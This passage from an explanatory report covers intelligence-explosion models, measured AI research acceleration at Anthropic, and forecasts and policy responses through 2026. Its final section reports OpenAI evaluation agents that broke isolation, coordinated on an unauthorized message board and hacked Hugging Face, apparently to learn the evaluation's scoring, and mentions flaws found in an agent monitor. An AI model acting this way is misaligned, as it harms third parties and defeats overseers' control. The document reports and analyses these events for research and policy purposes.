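With r = 2, growth accelerates as in Bostrom's second case, and infinitely many doublings occur within 3.4 years. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and with r = 0.5 it slows over time.

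Eth and Davidson estimated r from the record of human research. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown in several areas of machine learning and computer science. Software had probably improved faster, so r is probably above 1.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* made the case again in September 2026, with a larger group of 22 authors that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Its central estimates of r, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from about 1.2 to 1.9, as the journalist 董 reported in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If such returns persisted after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast as today in about a year and a half.

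Under the table's assumptions, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take 3.4 years at r = 1.9 and 6.3 years at r = 1.2. They would take 14.5 years at r = 0.9, where growth never runs away. The time to the first thousandfold gain therefore changes gradually, not abruptly, as r crosses 1. It depends at least as much on how long the first doubling takes, which a sudden supply of automated researchers could make short.

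The oldest objection to these models is that ideas get harder to find. The estimates of r already account for this, because they include the additional researchers that each past improvement required. The objection still applies if the difficulty of finding ideas starts to rise faster than it has in the past.

A single number also overstates how precise the allowance is. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the September paper's central r as 1.386. This is the ratio of two other estimates, 1.40 for how strongly progress responds to research labor and 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) caps the response to labor at 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The table sets it at exactly 1. Steady past growth reveals only the ratio, so both estimates could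 be lower by the same proportion without changing r. Acceleration would then be slower, because it depends on the difference between them.

### Whether researchers can do without more chips

As the number of AI researchers grew, so did the computing power they used for experiments. If much of the progress came from the added computing power, dividing progress by researchers alone makes the estimate of r too high. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

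Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computing power. Their model therefore rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. Computing power grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the length of the tasks that AI could complete. Because both grew so steadily, it is hard to tell from these trends which inputs produced the progress.

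Some evidence comes from algorithms that help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. Switching to the transformer had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 6 in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, by 28 at 10¹⁷, and by an extrapolated 91 at the scale of its debut in 2017. Researchers with only small computers would have seen much less reason to adopt it.

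The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for both sides. According to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. Better algorithms can evidently make up for scarce hardware, but DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale.

Eth and Davidson replied to this objection by arguing that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) granted that scale-dependent algorithms, whose gains depend on how much computing power is available, weaken the case for such an explosion. He argued that how much they weaken it depends on how companies measure progress. Comparing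 today's algorithms with those of 2019 on today's computers credits the algorithms with gains that only the growth in computing power made possible. Comparing algorithms every few months mostly avoids this error, because computing power hardly grows between comparisons. Davidson guessed that companies make these more frequent comparisons, and asked them to publish the data that would show it.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expected that progress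 might keep speeding up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an outside study, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, far faster than the yearly doubling Davidson assumed in 2023.

Kaplan's figures make it harder to argue that frontier progress comes mainly from ever-larger training runs. They do not settle the dispute about r, because the operations in a final training run do not include the experiments that led up to it. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A direct test would be to give one team many more automated researchers but no more chips, and measure how much faster it found improvements.

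### The time around the loop

Even with unlimited ideas, an AI company has to train a new model before that model can help design the next one, and training can take months. Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms also shorten training, so each generation could arrive sooner than the last.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the limits of that answer. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord used separate steps instead and tracked the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Ability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many trips fit in before it. Trips that keep halving in length do fit, like the doublings in Christiano's example. But if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total grows without limit, although each trip is shorter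 than the one before. Generation time must therefore shrink rapidly towards zero. The size of each improvement hardly matters, provided the improvements don't add up to a finite total.

Ord thought it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a tiny part of what makes AI better. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines would take decades. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different equations, in which any fixed delay in the loop prevents a runaway.

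This result concerns the shape of the curve and doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff. If the loop always took three months, and successive trips multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability would grow 1,024-fold in a year without a runaway in Ord's sense. Ord considered this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, the more likely outcome. He sketched a path where progress accelerates while AI takes over from people, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off near some limit. He added that merely speeding up human-speed progress tenfold would bring many of the same dangers.

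### Chips, factories and world output

Limits on chips and on software matter less if AI can also improve and build the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by how much of the supply chain is in the feedback loop. In a software explosion, AI improves only algorithms, data and the like. In an "AI-technology" explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a "full-stack" explosion, it also builds more of them. The wider loops are slower because factories take longer to change than code, but they remove the limit of a fixed stock of chips, which might stall the software loop.

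An industrial explosion would extend the feedback to the whole physical economy, with AI directing robots that build more robots, factories and power plants. The generation time would be the time a set of machines takes to produce a copy of itself, including the mining and construction.

In the standard economic theory of research, ideas get harder to find, so technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers keeps growing. AI changes the forecast because computers can do the research, and better technology or higher output can supply more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) found that growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, along with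 just 5% of the work in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years.

The usual economic counterargument is that bottlenecks limit the speedup. If a tenth of the work in a process still needs people, and nothing can substitute for it, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the whole process at most tenfold. Davidson and colleagues found that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, because the share of work that needs people then keeps shrinking. Their conclusion depends mostly on that condition. Software research might meet it years before construction or medicine does, in which case world output would lag well behind AI's abilities.

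Hyperbolic curves also have a poor record as forecasts. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The forecast failed because population growth stopped following the curve. A model of AI research could fail in the same way if r falls.

### Acting before full automation

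Christiano argued that progress would be continuous, and hoped that people could learn from each generation of weaker AI. Progress is still continuous in these models, but people have much less time to learn. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell accelerating research from steady research, assuming the September paper's returns, an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months and no delay in the loop. If each new idea improves software by 1%, an observer who sees every idea arrive needs about seven months to be reasonably sure, and then has about ten months left before the model's runaway point. If each idea doubles efficiency, the observer needs about 17 months and has less than two left. These numbers are illustrative. Actual observers would do worse, because they see product launches and incomplete records rather than every idea.

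Ord reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave over the entire range, so measurements over a limited part of it cannot confirm or rule out runaway growth. He suggested requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether each cycle of AI improvement was getting shorter.

If the evidence will arrive late, precautions have to be in place before it does. Eth and Davidson recommended putting strong technical safeguards in place before anyone automates AI research. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors warned that the "window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They worried about rivalry as well as loss of control. If research ran at ten times today's speed, a company's six-month lead would equal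 five years of progress at today's pace. That company could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump in AI capability.

According to GovAI, governments could act in advance by placing auditors inside the leading companies, requiring reports on how much of the research AI does, and limiting how fast capabilities increase. They could also prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments and develop tools to verify an international agreement on pacing. Getting the facts may be difficult even when a company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

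Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." He also pointed out that the text-prediction measure does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based only on text prediction could therefore miss some of the gains that matter most for automating research.

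## Forecasts compared with measured AI progress, up to December 2026

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Pachocki's proposed limits depend partly on text prediction, which has improved very smoothly for years. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The error is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation reduces it by about 11% from any starting point on the curve.

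But users care more about a language model's skills than its prediction error. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed skills that small models lacked and larger ones acquired rather abruptly. For instance, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations could barely do three-digit arithmetic, and bigger versions did markedly better. This looked like a small example of the jumps Yudkowsky expected.

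Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced much of the abruptness. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. With partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run. But developers who track partial credit can often anticipate a leap.

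The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which smooths out jumps on single tests. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this increase as faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. AI Impacts measured jumps in older technologies by how many years of progress at the past rate they equalled, and its list of large jumps included only those of at least ten years. By that measure, the five-point increase equals about four months.

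A faster rate of progress would matter more for takeoff than a one-time jump of that size. Public scores are a poor way to detect a faster rate, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how much AI speeds up research had already proved difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in the first half of 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers then declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small.

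Company figures tend to overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic models this increase would still imply that researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if code quality had not changed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research, which included a small staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a "no".

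METR then sent in a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team mainly used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

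| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. METR offered two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with rivals would be misleading, rather than Anthropic's own rise.

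The same data bear on whether progress jumped. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) granted that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but argued that scores from unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether progress simply sped up or jumped once and sped up by a smaller amount. The two possibilities lead to different forecasts because a jump may not happen again.

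METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

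Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most important findings for takeoff, but the redactions make it one of the hardest to verify. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

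AECI also covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models have little room left to improve on many of its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Measured growth rates may be more reliable than measured levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's series on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the lengths themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

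### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, argued that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned as follows:

1. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must have supplied all of the extra speed. If algorithms used to account for half of progress, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
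2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery varies with the square root of labor when computing power stays on its old path. Labor must then be 4 to 9 times as effective.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra put the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times.

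A tenfold speed-up in this sense is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passed. This is far more useful than having ten times the staff, because people in large teams slow each other down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition in the spring of 2026, and described even a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely at the time.

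The second assumption affects the result most. If the pace of discovery varied with labor to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range in step 2 would be about 2.7 to 4.8. At a power of 0.3, it would be 10 to 39. Cotra noted that Anthropic employees had reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but those figures came from informal Slack polls, to which METR gave little weight.

Cotra thought that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. Compounding is harder, however, if experiments matter as much as she assumed. Without extra computing power, the pace of discovery would then rise only with the square root of researchers' speed, so each further increase in speed would add less. Doubling the pace again would require AI to make researchers four times faster than they are now, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to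 find.

### Forecasts after the assessment

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The AI Futures Project was also surprised. This forecasting group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and had since moved its forecasts later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%.

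They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their methods for dating the superhuman researcher disagree by more than a year. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives the end of 2027 at the latest, and extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. This earliest date comes from the model that had just failed its latest test, and Lifland and colleagues said they could not reach strong conclusions about why. Most of these methods also draw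 on data about Anthropic, so the agreement among them is weaker support than it seems.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and complained that many people were reacting to news they should have absorbed months earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

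Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems by combining persistence with ideas from neighboring fields. Ord, whose analysis of generation times gave reasons to doubt a runaway, has pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replied that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because a company only wants to know whether a training recipe works. The analogy with mathematics is good for recipes that take little computing power to test, but weaker when each test takes a large training run, because persistence requires many tests.

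### Reasons for doubt

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more skeptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That 20% is still far higher than the under 1% chance Hanson gave a sudden local takeoff in 2008, although Hanson was judging a narrower scenario.

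Economic data give the skeptics some support. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." World output is growing far more slowly than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. However, slow adoption of AI would produce the same figures.

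Surveys of researchers are now a poor guide because the field has moved so quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a large survey from late 2023, nearly three years before METR's assessment. Most respondents gave at least roughly even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task.

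### Christiano in 2026

Christiano had long been the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In an interview with Patel the same month, he described very rapid progress very soon and a potential takeover within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz.

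Takeover here means that AI seizes control from people. Christiano's two statements cover different periods, and the one about the shorter period describes a possible outcome, not the most likely one. Neither is a probability that superintelligence will arrive within a year, because a superintelligent AI could leave people in charge and a weaker one could displace them.

His 2018 claim that ability would grow continuously is compatible with this and with METR's figures. His expectation that continuity would give policymakers time to respond has changed, and he now wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Suppose that world output first doubles within a single year in 2029. For takeoff to count as slow by his test, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. After 3% growth in both 2025 and 2026, that would take about 37%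 growth in both 2027 and 2028. Takeoff on a three-year schedule would therefore very probably count as fast by his test, even without a jump in AI's abilities.

### Pausing, pacing and the Hugging Face break-in

While METR's team was at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace, which suggests that such a call does little without a rule that binds the company making it.

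According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

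METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thought it had already met.

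A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the best estimate is 1.9 and its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic waits until it is sure, it may act a year late, when each year brings as much progress as two years did before. It could instead act as soon as the interval includes 2 and accept some false alarms.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the training recipe for one. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill, which has not become law, to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Mowshowitz added that a good plan must work whether or not the crucial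 events come in 2027, which is a reason to avoid emergency measures that nobody could sustain for long.

The clearest candidate for a warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

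OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," and it led to closer scrutiny. California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the working system, but METR had not verified the fixes.

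The agents also acted before they could hide their actions completely, whereas Yudkowsky feared a capable AI would wait until it could, so their developers got a chance to learn from them. But the break-in did not slow development of stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that California sued. Cotra considered METR's measurements at Anthropic much more important news about AI risk than the attack.
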